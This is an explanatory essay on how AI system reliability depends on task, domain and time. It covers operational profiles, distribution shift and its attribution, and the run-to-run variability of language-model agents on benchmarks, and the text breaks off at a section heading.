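# How AI performance depends on task, domain and time, and what it takes to characterise reliability in use

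## What reliability means for an AI system

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period, or a stated number of tasks, under stated conditions. Engineers developed the idea for hardware and then for ordinary software. It now matters for AI systems as different as a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, a driverless car, a chatbot, and an AI agent (a language model that takes actions through software tools). Each system's success rate depends on what people ask it to do, where and for whom it is used, and when. A claim that a system is "92% accurate" is therefore of limited use to a buyer who doesn't know which cases it was tested on.

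### The definition and its neighbours

The standard definition of software reliability, from the American National Standards Institute, is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. Lyu, in *Chapter 1* of a 1990s handbook on software reliability engineering, identifies its three components as failure, time and environment.

Lyu defines a failure as the user perceiving that the program has stopped delivering the service they expect, and a fault as the defect in the code that causes it. A fault that no user ever triggers produces no failures, so identical code can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. Time can be measured in hours or in the number of program runs, phone calls or transactions. For a machine that runs continuously, reliability is usually written as R(t), the probability that the first failure comes later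 than time t. For a chatbot, it makes more sense to count tasks. The environment, or operational environment, is everything the system meets in use that can affect its success: inputs, users, tools, permissions, physical setting and period.

The first component is hard to apply to language models. Traditional software fails when it departs from its specification. Language models have no specification, so any reliability figure for one depends on someone's scoring rule, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. For example, a summary of a patient's notes that omits a drug dose is a failure for the nurse but perhaps not for the billing clerk.

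Accuracy is a simpler quantity than reliability. It is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of test cases, which may not resemble the cases the system will handle in use. Accuracy alone also doesn't show how likely the system is to complete a long run of work without a failure.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions get worse. Some researchers use the term to mean resistance to deliberate attack, while others exclude attacks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), for example, tests only natural variation and incidental faults. Under either definition, robustness differs from reliability, because a mediocre system can lose very little performance as conditions worsen, and a brittle one can be reliable if the disturbances that break it almost never occur.

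Safety depends on how bad the failures are. A hospital delivery robot that completes 9,999 of 10,000 trips but knocks a patient over on the other is reliable and unsafe, while one that stops and calls for help at every closed door fails often without hurting anyone. Accuracy doesn't capture this difference because it counts every error equally. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) lists this equal weighting among the unstated assumptions in evaluations, and contrasts a vision model that misses a pedestrian on the pavement with one that misses a pedestrian crossing the road.

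Other sources define reliability differently. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes that the term has no standardised definition and that its meaning varies between industries. A review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), treats reliability as six dimensions, including robustness and safety. These make a sensible checklist, but an operator who wants to know how likely the system is to get through the week's work needs a probability, which six separate scores don't supply.

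### Task, domain and time

The dependence of performance on circumstances can be written as a function:

p(x, d, t) = the probability that the system succeeds on task x, in domain d, at time t.

The task is what someone asks the system to do, including how hard and how long it is. The domain is the setting the inputs come from, such as a hospital, a city, a language or a group of users. Time covers anything that changes from one date to another, including the system itself if its maker updates it.

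Task and domain are easy to confuse. A cleaning robot and a delivery robot in the same hospital share a domain, because they work around the same corridors, lifts, staff and visitors, but their tasks differ. The cleaning robot has to cover the whole floor and can come back later to a patch where people are standing, while the delivery robot has to reach a particular door with its load intact before the load is needed. A good record for one is therefore weak evidence about the other. If the delivery robot moves to a second hospital with older lifts and narrower doorways, its task stays the same but the domain changes. If it stays in the first hospital until builders close a corridor, only the time has changed.

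Distinguishing task, domain and time is useful because problems with each have different remedies. If the problem is long deliveries, the hospital can assign shorter ones. If the problem is the second hospital, somebody has to test there. If the problem is the building work, last year's test is out of date. The boundaries aren't always clear, though, and usage varies. Many papers on language models call subject areas such as coding and law "domains", but under the definitions above they are kinds of task.

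### The operational profile

Real use mixes many kinds of demand, some common and some rare. An operational profile is a probability distribution that gives the frequency of each kind. John Musa of AT&T's Bell Laboratories did much to establish the idea. No tester can try every combination of inputs to a serious program, so Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, proposed sampling test cases in proportion to the profile. The tester records the execution time between failures and stops once they can conclude from a statistical model, at a chosen level of confidence, that failures are rare enough. The resulting claim covers a stated number of hours in what they called a "probabilistically defined environment" and does not guarantee that the software won't fail.

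*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) described a systematic way to develop an operational profile and use it to decide where development effort should go. Musa gave a worked example in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article for software testers. The product, Fone Follower, forwarded a subscriber's calls to whatever number the subscriber had entered. Processing fax calls received 17% of the 500 test cases, or 85. Musa thought the frequencies for a profile were usually easy enough to find, in records from an earlier release or in the business case for the product, and that even a profile with errors was far better than none.

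With a profile in hand, expected success is a weighted sum. If the demands fall into K kinds, kind k makes up a share w_k of use, and the system succeeds on a proportion p_k of that kind, then

S = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_K p_K, where the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones. In a clinic where 90% of cases are routine, its overall success rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. In a referral centre where half the cases are unusual, it is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. The system is the same in both places, so the 14-point difference comes entirely from the mix of cases. The share of unusual cases is 40 percentage points higher at the referral centre, and the system's success rate on unusual cases is 35 points lower than on routine ones.

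Lyu made a similar point about ordinary software, which doesn't wear out but can become less reliable when its usage changes abruptly. Some writers on AI instead describe systems as ageing. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a "wear-out" phase in which new data move beyond what the system learned from. The term is a reasonable warning to keep checking a system, but it can mislead as an explanation because the model itself may not have changed since release.

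*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that a less capable system whose failures follow identifiable features of the task is much easier to deploy than a higher-scoring one that fails unpredictably. In the example, a clinic that can recognise the unusual cases can send them to a person and use the system for the rest, where it succeeds 95% of the time. The clinic could not separate cases this way if the system failed at random on 8.5% of them.

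### From one task to a hundred

S is the chance of success on one task drawn from the profile. Reliability over a run of work is a harder standard. If each task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n tasks without a failure is p multiplied by itself n times:

R(n) = pⁿ.

A system that succeeds on 99% of tasks has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure (R(100) = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to fail on only about one task in 2,000. Long runs also magnify the effect of differences in case mix. The system in the clinic, at 91.5% success per case, has about a 17% chance of completing 20 cases in a row without a failure, while the same system in the referral centre, at 77.5%, has about a 0.6% chance.

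The chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure depends on how failures are distributed as well as on the average success rate. If failures are independent, a system that succeeds on 99% of tasks has a 37% chance of completing 100 without a failure. If 1% of users make only a kind of request that always fails and the other 99% never see a failure, average success is still 99%, but 99% of users complete 100 tasks without a failure. If the system fails on exactly one job in each batch of 100, such as the month-end report, the average is again 99%, but no batch finishes without a failure.

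Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply Musa's scheme to language models with this restriction in mind. They define reliability as R(n, π), the probability of no failures in the next n tasks when the tasks are drawn independently from a profile π. A "task" may be a whole series of related prompts, but each task must start in a fresh session with no memory of the previous one. They state that agents which carry memory or the effects of tool use from one task to the next violate the independence assumption and need a different model. For such an agent, R(n) is still a product, but each factor is the probability of success given everything that has happened before, and a test that resets the system between cases cannot measure those probabilities.

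### The profile inside a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and developers usually report the result as a single percentage. That percentage is a weighted sum of the system's scores on each kind of question, and the weights are each kind's share of the set. These weights amount to an operational profile, even if the benchmark's makers never considered one. They usually reflect which questions the makers could collect rather than what any user will ask.

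Scores collected by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show how much this can matter. They ran several models on two sets of programming problems and two of reading comprehension questions. The percentages below are for a single attempt at each question. The two OpenAI models date from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025.

| Kind of question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
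| Basic Python | 47.1 | 44.0 | 45.0 |
| Data-science Python | 42.0 | 49.0 | 49.3 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 90.9 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 55.2 | 82.0 | 84.0 |

With the two sets weighted equally within each subject, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 user who spends 80% of their time on programming and 20% on reading should expect about 55% success, and a user with the reverse split about 79%.

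The profile can even change which model looks better, so no single ranking is right for every user. For someone whose work is half basic Python and half yes/no questions, GPT-4o would score 69% and GPT-4o mini 66.5%, a gap small enough that chance might explain it. For someone with equal parts of the other two kinds of question, GPT-4o would score 49% and GPT-4o mini 65.5%. GPT-4o's multiple-choice score is odd enough that a buyer should want to see it repeated.

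The paper's baseline profile weights each set by its number of questions. The paper acknowledges that this is a stand-in and wouldn't suit a real deployment, for which it points to usage records such as OpenAI's report on how people use ChatGPT. Musa's optimism about finding the frequencies looks least secure for a general-purpose chatbot. Unlike a phone-forwarding service, it has no short list of operations, and its users keep finding new things to ask. Standards work is nonetheless moving towards Musa's approach. A proposal for a standard on assessing AI reliability, on file at the Bureau of Indian Standards, refers to function without failure, for the intended time, under given conditions "for operational profiles".

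### The same-distribution assumption

A test score predicts performance in use only if the test cases and the cases in use come from the same distribution. Machine-learning researchers commonly assume that they do, and that the cases are independent of one another ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the "closed-world assumption" when developers extend it to training, testing and operation together. If it holds, accuracy on a large enough random test set will be close to accuracy in use, and developers don't need to consider profiles.

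Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers from language-processing and computer-vision conferences held between 2017 and 2021 to measure how much researchers relied on same-distribution tests. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and only 53 used any other kind. Same-distribution tests give researchers the controlled comparison they need to find out whether a new learning method generalises at all. However, the results can mislead a hospital or a car maker that treats them as a forecast of how the system will perform in use.

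In an open environment, the assumption fails for ordinary reasons. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that start to blur, rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated, and cases too dangerous or expensive to collect. Developers can state limits on where a system may work (its operational design domain), but these don't determine how often each kind of case occurs within them.

A test can mislead because the weights in the weighted sum differ between the test and actual use, or because the success rates do. If only the weights differ, the tester can correct the result without running new cases. A tester who learns that half of the referral centre's cases are unusual can calculate the 77.5%, as long as the 95% and the 60% still hold. If the centre's cases are unusual in a way that the test set didn't include, the 60% is wrong, and the tester needs new cases from the centre to find out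 by how much.

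## How a change of conditions changes performance

Changes in the mix of cases and in the success rates are both forms of distribution shift, a difference between a system's training or test conditions and the conditions in which people use it. Statisticians distinguish several kinds of shift and have methods for estimating how much each contributed to a fall in performance.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

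Let x be an input and y the correct answer for it. The probability of meeting the two together factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. P(y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(x | y) is how likely each input is for a given answer.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, someone who uses a plant-identification app in their garden might take it on holiday to the Alps and photograph gentians instead of roses. The correct label for any given photograph is the same as before, but the app may do worse. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on credit-risk models, explains that a sound model can deteriorate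 in this way because its training data contained few cases like those in the new population.

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. People with flu have much the same symptoms in January as in July, but far more people have flu in January.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Suppose a model predicts from floor area and number of bedrooms whether a flat rents for more than £1,500 a month. If a letting agent trains it on flats in Leeds and uses it in London, it will misclassify ordinary flats, because the same flat rents for more in London. Concept shift is also called concept drift, outcome shift or Y|X-shift.

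These categories overlap more than the definitions suggest, because label shift usually changes P(y | x) too. Suppose 90% of people with flu have a fever, and 5% of people without it do. When 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, about 67% of those with a fever have flu. When only 1% have flu, the figure falls to about 15%, even though people with flu are just as likely to have a fever as before.

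Data alone may not show which description of a change is right. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a simple linear model. The model's error rises by the same amount whether y causes x and the average of y shifts, or x causes y and the average of x shifts. To attribute the rise to the right cause, an analyst has to know the direction of causation from another source.

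### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

Overall error, like overall success, is a weighted sum. If r(x) is the probability that a model gets input x wrong, and only the frequencies of the inputs change, from P(x) to Q(x), the error rate changes by

Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] r(x).

A change in the mix of inputs does not affect a model's average performance if the model does equally well on the inputs that became more common and on those that became rarer. For example, a plant identification app that is as good at gentians as at roses will do just as well in the Alps, where gentians are more common, and one that is better at gentians will improve.

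Many statistical checks test only whether the data have changed, so they flag harmless shifts. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) simulated a move between two settings and found that three existing tests flagged one of the shifted variables even though the model didn't use it and the outcome didn't depend on it.

The opposite mistake, missing a real drop in performance, is more dangerous. Flats in London and Leeds have similar floor areas and bedroom counts, so a check that compares new inputs with old ones would show little difference while the model misjudged a large share of the London flats. Watching the model's outputs wouldn't help much either. *ShapShift* (2026) describes a method for explaining changes in a model's predictions, which an operator can observe without knowing the correct answers. But the rent model gives the same prediction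 for identical flats in the two cities, even when the correct answers differ.

### Splitting a fall in performance

Suppose a system mistranscribes 5% of quiet phone calls and 20% of noisy ones. If 80% of calls are quiet and 20% are noisy, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. If the mix changes to 50/50, the overall error rate rises to 12.5%. If the error rate on noisy calls also rises to 30%, the overall error rate becomes 17.5%.

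The move from 8% to 12.5% is pure covariate shift. A tester could have predicted it from the old test results using importance weighting, which weights each old case by Q(x)/P(x), the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. Here the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a quiet call and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a noisy one. Reweighting the old results could not have predicted the further rise to 17.5%.

How much of the 9.5-point rise we attribute to each change depends on which we count first. If we count the change of mix first, it accounts for 4.5 points, and the worse performance on noisy calls accounts for the other 5.

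| | Mix changed first | Noisy-call error changed first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting error | 8% | 8% |
| After one change | 12.5% | 10% |
| After both changes | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Points attributed to the mix | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Points attributed to noisy-call error | 5 | 2 |

The disagreement is over 3 points that appear only when both changes happen. The share of noisy calls rises by 30 percentage points, and each noisy call is 10 percentage points more likely to fail than before, which gives 0.3 × 10 = 3. Those 3 points are attributed to whichever change is counted second. Singh and colleagues always count the change in inputs first, so their formula would give 4.5 and 5. This convention is reasonable, but the result partly depends on it.

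#### Shapley values

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by averaging each change's effect over every possible order. This average is called a Shapley value, after a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a joint gain fairly among players, which here are the changes. The mix gets (4.5 + 7.5)/2 = 6 points and the noisy-call error gets (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, for a total of 9.5. A change that makes no difference to performance in any combination gets zero. Three changes have six possible orders and ten have over 3.6 million, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations for long lists.

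A Shapley value assigns each cause a fair share of the increase in error, but it doesn't predict how much fixing that cause would help. Restoring the old mix would cut the error rate from 17.5% to 10%, a gain of 7.5 points, although the mix has a Shapley value of 6 points. Restoring the old performance on noisy calls would gain 5 points, compared with a Shapley value of 3.5. A manager deciding what to fix should probably look at these gains instead of the Shapley values.

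The method also needs a diagram of which variables cause which. Zhang and colleagues assume that the analyst has one, but Singh and colleagues object that analysts often don't. The approach Singh and colleagues propose tests whether a shift in a few named variables would explain the drop in performance.

Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, used Shapley values to attribute performance losses in models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. They had scans of 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven annotators, and measured performance by the overlap between the model's outline and the annotator's. When they tested a model against an annotator it had not learned from, the change in annotation accounted for 7.4 points of lost overlap on average, and the change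 in images for 1.6. When they tested it on scans from a different centre, the images accounted for 6.5 points and the annotation for 2.6. This pattern is plausible, but the standard deviations were mostly larger than the averages (8.9 points for the 7.4-point average, for example), so the averages don't reliably predict the losses from any single change of annotator or centre. Gordaliza and colleagues also say that the attributions still need checking on synthetic data where the right answer is known.

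#### Comparing on shared ground

Suppose the transcription system also starts to receive calls in Welsh, and its training data had none. It has no old error rate on Welsh calls, so the question of whether that rate has got worse has no answer. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare old and new error rates only on inputs that are reasonably common in both settings. They construct a "shared distribution", with weights proportional to

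P(x) Q(x) / [P(x) + Q(x)],

which is small if the input is rare in either setting. For the quiet and noisy calls, this gives a mix of about 68% quiet and 32% noisy. The path from 8% to 17.5% then has three steps:

- Moving from the old mix to the shared mix, at the old error rates, raises the error from 8% to 9.76%.
- Switching to the new error rates, on the shared mix, raises it to 12.93%. This is the part due to concept shift, 3.17 points.
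- Moving from the shared mix to the new mix, at the new error rates, raises it to 17.5%.

The change of mix accounts for the other 6.33 points. Cai and colleagues admit that the split between the two mix steps can be somewhat arbitrary and that other shared distributions would also work, but in their tests the choice made little difference to the conclusions.

With real data, P(x) and Q(x) are unknown, so the analyst trains a second model to predict which setting an input came from. The inputs it can't place confidently are the ones shared by both settings, and they get the most weight. The analyst still needs some correct answers from the new setting, but far fewer than training a new model there would require.

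They tested the method on US census data, using models that predict whether a person has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew what the method should find.

| How the training data differed from the target | Main cause found | Remedy | Accuracy on target, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia instead of Maryland, with education left out | Concept shift | Add education to the inputs | 61% → 70% |
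| Only people aged 25 or under | Inputs rare or absent in training | Collect data on older people | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | Change of mix | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

Reweighting the training data is the simplest remedy, but it works only when the data already include the cases that matter. If the data cover only young people, for example, reweighting them will not teach a model how employment works at age 50.

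The West Virginia case also shows that whether a change counts as concept shift or covariate shift depends on which variables are in the data. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. If education is missing from the inputs, two people with identical inputs have different chances of being employed in the two states, which is concept shift. Adding education to the inputs turns much of that difference into covariate shift, a change in the mix of people.

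The same could be true of the phone calls. Suppose the system gets 15% of noisy calls wrong when the caller holds the phone and 45% when the caller uses a speakerphone. If the share of noisy calls made on speakerphone rises from a sixth to a half, the error rate on noisy calls rises from 20% to 30%, although the system is as good at each kind of call as before. An operator who doesn't record speakerphone use would see what looks like worse performance on the same kind of call.

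### Which kind dominates in practice

The best evidence suggests that most shifts in tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) are not covariate shifts, the kind that reweighting and similar methods can do much to correct. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called WhyShift from US census records, traffic accidents and taxi journeys. They trained models in one place or period, tested them in another, and used Cai and colleagues' method to divide up the loss in performance.

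One paper examined 169 pairs of settings in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and attributed most of the damage to concept shift. Its introduction puts the share of pairs at 80%, while its results section says that concept shift accounted for over half the fall in 87.2% of pairs. Concept shift accounted for 89% of a 10.3-point fall when an income model moved from California to Puerto Rico, and for all of a 16.1-point fall when a taxi model moved from New York to Bogotá. By contrast, it accounted for only 13% of a 6.4-point fall when an insurance-coverage model trained on 2010 data was tested on 2017 data.

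Liu and colleagues suspect that the reason is missing variables, as in the employment example. A census row doesn't contain the local cost of living or the state of the job market. They expect the problem to be milder for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what is needed to find the answer. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, who attributed most of the lost accuracy on tumour images from five hospitals to covariate shift. But the brain-scan study shows that experts can disagree about the correct answer for the same image, and a change of expert is then a concept shift.

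The choice of comparison matters too. Liu and colleagues also trained models on the largest demographic group and tested them on the smallest, using several datasets common in research that compares such groups. The models came close to the best error rate that the same kind of model could achieve on the smallest group, so the relation between inputs and outcomes mostly carried over. The 80% or 87% figure describes moves between places and periods in a handful of datasets, and I wouldn't expect it to hold for every tabular dataset.

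Concept shift also makes it harder to choose between models, because their ranking in one setting becomes a less reliable guide to their ranking in the next. When Liu and colleagues constructed a covariate shift by training mostly on younger people and testing mostly on older ones, accuracy in the old setting explained 84% of the variation in accuracy in the new one. For accident models that moved from California to Oregon, where concept shift caused 60% of the loss, accuracy in the old setting explained only 4%. The effect was uneven, since old accuracy still explained 51% for the taxi models, where concept shift caused all of the loss.

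An August 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, extended the work to eight datasets and 45 methods. Concept shift was still the most common kind of shift. Methods designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones, and routine choices such as model type affected performance more than the settings meant to provide robustness.

### A bound on error in a new setting

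Without correct answers from the new setting, how much can anyone guarantee about performance there? The best-known theoretical answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model h, chosen from some class of possible models, the bound in its basic form is

e_new(h) ≤ e_old(h) + ½d + λ.

The term e_old(h) is the model's error rate in the old setting, which an ordinary test estimates. The term ½d measures how much the inputs have changed. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate in each setting, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of models. Estimating it requires only unlabelled inputs. The term λ is the lowest sum of old-setting and new-setting error rates that any single model in the class can achieve. If λ is small, at least one model works well in both settings.

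The guarantee is often too loose to be very useful as a forecast. In the phone-call example, the old error rate is 8%. If the class contains two models that differ only on noisy calls, ½d is 30%, because the share of noisy calls rose by 30 percentage points. The bound is then 38% plus λ, while the actual error rate is 17.5%.

λ is the term that nobody can measure without labels. Imagine that the inputs stay exactly the same but every correct answer flips from yes to no or from no to yes. The unlabelled data look identical and ½d is zero, yet a model with an 8% error rate now has a 92% error rate. Any model's two error rates add up to 100%, so λ is 100%. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of Columbia University slides, gives a version of the bound that replaces λ with the average gap between the old and new rules for the correct answer, which makes the connection to concept shift plainer.

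Some methods try to improve performance by shrinking d. One of them, DANN, trains a neural network to represent old and new inputs so that they are hard to tell apart, which it can do by discarding information that distinguishes them. Cai and colleagues examined why DANN had failed to beat ordinary training on satellite images from later years. It reduced the loss due to the change in inputs, as intended, but the loss due to a changed relation between the network's representation and the correct answer grew, and the model was no better overall.

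### Features that predict only locally

Whether a shift harms performance also depends on what the model learned. Suppose a parcel company trains a model to recognise fragile parcels from photographs. A model that relies on shape and packaging would be right 75% of the time at every depot. A model that relies on tape colour alone would be right 90% of the time at the depot that supplied the training photographs, where a glassware seller uses orange tape. It would be right 10% of the time at another depot, where the main user of orange tape is a bookseller.

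Training rewards accuracy, so it favours a model that relies on the tape. A test on more photographs from the first depot would confirm this choice, because the tape model would score 15 points higher than one that uses shape. At the second depot, the tape model scores 65 points lower. Researchers call a feature like the tape a spurious feature or a shortcut. The move between depots is a concept shift for a model that relies on tape, but it does not harm one that relies on shape.

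Singh and colleagues found a real feature of this sort in a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average when they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, and by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of patients at the new hospital. Their method pointed to the number of emergency-department visits. They then found that the two hospitals' data recorded these visits differently, so the same number meant different things. After they corrected the records, the change in inputs no longer caused a statistically significant drop in any subgroup. The correction took little effort, and retraining on more patients from the first hospital would not have revealed the need for it.

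### Models with equal scores

A shortcut wins because it scores better in training. Sometimes, however, several solutions tie. Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training and test data. Then every model of the form

f(x) = a x₁ + (1 − a) x₂

makes the same predictions on those data, whatever the value of a. On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the prediction is a, which could be anything. The test gives no reason to prefer one value to another, so the choice falls to accidents of training such as the random starting point.

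In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in use. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation in accuracy across the copies was about 0.1 percentage points on the standard test, but about 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the images.

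A retrained model may not be as reliable as the old copy, even if both get the same test score. An equal score shows only that the copies perform equally well on average over the test cases. They may still differ on pixelated images or under any other condition that the test left out. Testers therefore have to examine the copy that will go into use, under conditions that resemble that use.

### Large pretrained models

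Most of these experiments used small models trained for a single purpose. Large language models learn from far more varied data, so fewer inputs should be unfamiliar to them. Some shortcuts should also be less useful, because one that works at a single parcel depot does little to help a model trained on data from thousands.

Broad training can't supply a fact that is missing from the input. A chatbot trained on a great deal of rental data still can't price a flat if the user doesn't say which city it is in. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) tested whether a language model's general knowledge helps with concept shift in tables. The researchers wrote out each row as text, used a language model to turn it into a list of numbers, and trained predictors on those numbers. This step alone improved robustness inconsistently. The method worked much better when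 they also adapted the predictors with as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting.

Underspecification is harder to study in the largest models, because repeating the ResNet-50 experiment would mean training such a model many times, which few organisations besides its developer could afford. D'Amour and colleagues did find the same problem in pretrained models of their day, including copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. The copies had similar test scores but differed in how strongly they relied on associations between gender and occupation.

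For a cheaper comparison, an operator can run several models with similar benchmark scores on a sample of their own cases. When the models disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, so those cases are worth labelling first. Agreement is a less reliable sign that the models are right, because models trained on much the same data may have learned the same shortcut.

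## Variation when the task stays the same

Once trained, the rent model in the last section always gives the same answer for the same flat, but a language-model agent may process a refund correctly and then, a minute later, fail at the same refund for the same customer. Anyone comparing an agent's results between two hospitals, or between June and July, first needs to know how much those results vary when nothing has changed.

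### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token i a score z_i, then picks token i with probability proportional to exp(z_i/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first about 73% of the time at T = 1 and about 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0, it always picks the token with the highest score.

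Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, while 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. The effect is usually tiny, but if two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and everything the agent writes afterwards builds on that token.

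Other variation comes from small changes in the input that a user wouldn't regard as a new task. One customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". A database returns the price before the departure time, or a date in another format. A search tool times out. Changes in wording and format are technically small covariate shifts, but they are so common in normal use that an operator can't prevent them.

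### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Some of the most detailed measurements come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper by a team at Princeton University. It tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The paper used 165 of these questions. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The paper based its results on 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

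Each agent attempted every task five times at temperature zero, or at the default temperature for reasoning models, which don't let users set it. The team then had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats and made some tool calls fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

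They grouped the results into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the team measured | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Agreement between runs in outcome, in actions and in cost | Average of the three |
| Robustness | Accuracy after rewording, format changes and tool faults | Average of three ratios of changed to normal accuracy, each capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Match between stated confidence c and outcome y (1 or 0) | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
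| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity) |

The overall score is the average of the first three. It leaves out safety because an average can hide rare disasters. The score is called reliability, but it isn't the probability of working without failure.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while the composite score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. In the Princeton team's online table *Consistency on GAIA*, an agent with 20.0% accuracy has a composite score of 0.76 and one with 71.5% accuracy has 0.82. In the team's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has a composite score of 0.69 and one with 83.1% has 0.88. The accuracy gap is about 51 points in both pairs, but the composite score differs by 0.06 on GAIA and 0.19 on τ-bench.

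### Scoring agreement between runs

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the team's outcome-consistency score for that task is

(2p − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task with a 90% success rate scores 0.8² = 0.64, and one with a 50% success rate scores 0. A task on which the agent always succeeds scores 1, but so does one on which it always fails, because the outcome never varies.

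The exact value of p is unknown, so the team estimated it as the share of successes in five runs. This inflates the scores on average. When p is 50%, the true score is 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so the measured score is always above 0. All five runs agree 1 time in 16, which scores 1. They split four to one 5 times in 16, which scores 0.36, and three to two 10 times in 16, which scores 0.04. The average is (1 × 1 + 5 × 0.36 + 10 × 0.04)/16 = 0.2. In general, if the true score is C, the average measured score from K independent runs is C + (1 − C)/K, so a measured 0.70 from five runs corresponds to a true score of about 0.63.

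The consistency scores are easier to understand as a disagreement rate, the chance that one of two attempts at the same task succeeds and the other fails. For a single task, this rate is 2p(1 − p), which is half of 1 − C. The GAIA agent with 71.5% accuracy has a measured outcome consistency of 0.70, which means two attempts disagree on about 19% of tasks after correcting for the small number of runs. A τ-bench agent with 72.3% accuracy has a measured score of 0.58, or about 26% disagreement after the same correction.

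This rate shows how large a difference chance alone can produce between two tests. When an agent takes the same N tasks twice, only the tasks on which the two runs disagree can change its accuracy, and each is equally likely to raise or lower it. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is

√(d/N),

where d is the disagreement rate. For the τ-bench agent, this is √(0.26/26), or 10 percentage points. Suppose an airline runs those 26 tasks once in June and once in July, and accuracy falls by 10 points. That fall would be poor evidence that anything had changed. With five runs each month, the standard deviation would be about 4.5 points. Using different tasks in July would add still more variation.

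The Princeton team found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

### Once in k attempts or every time

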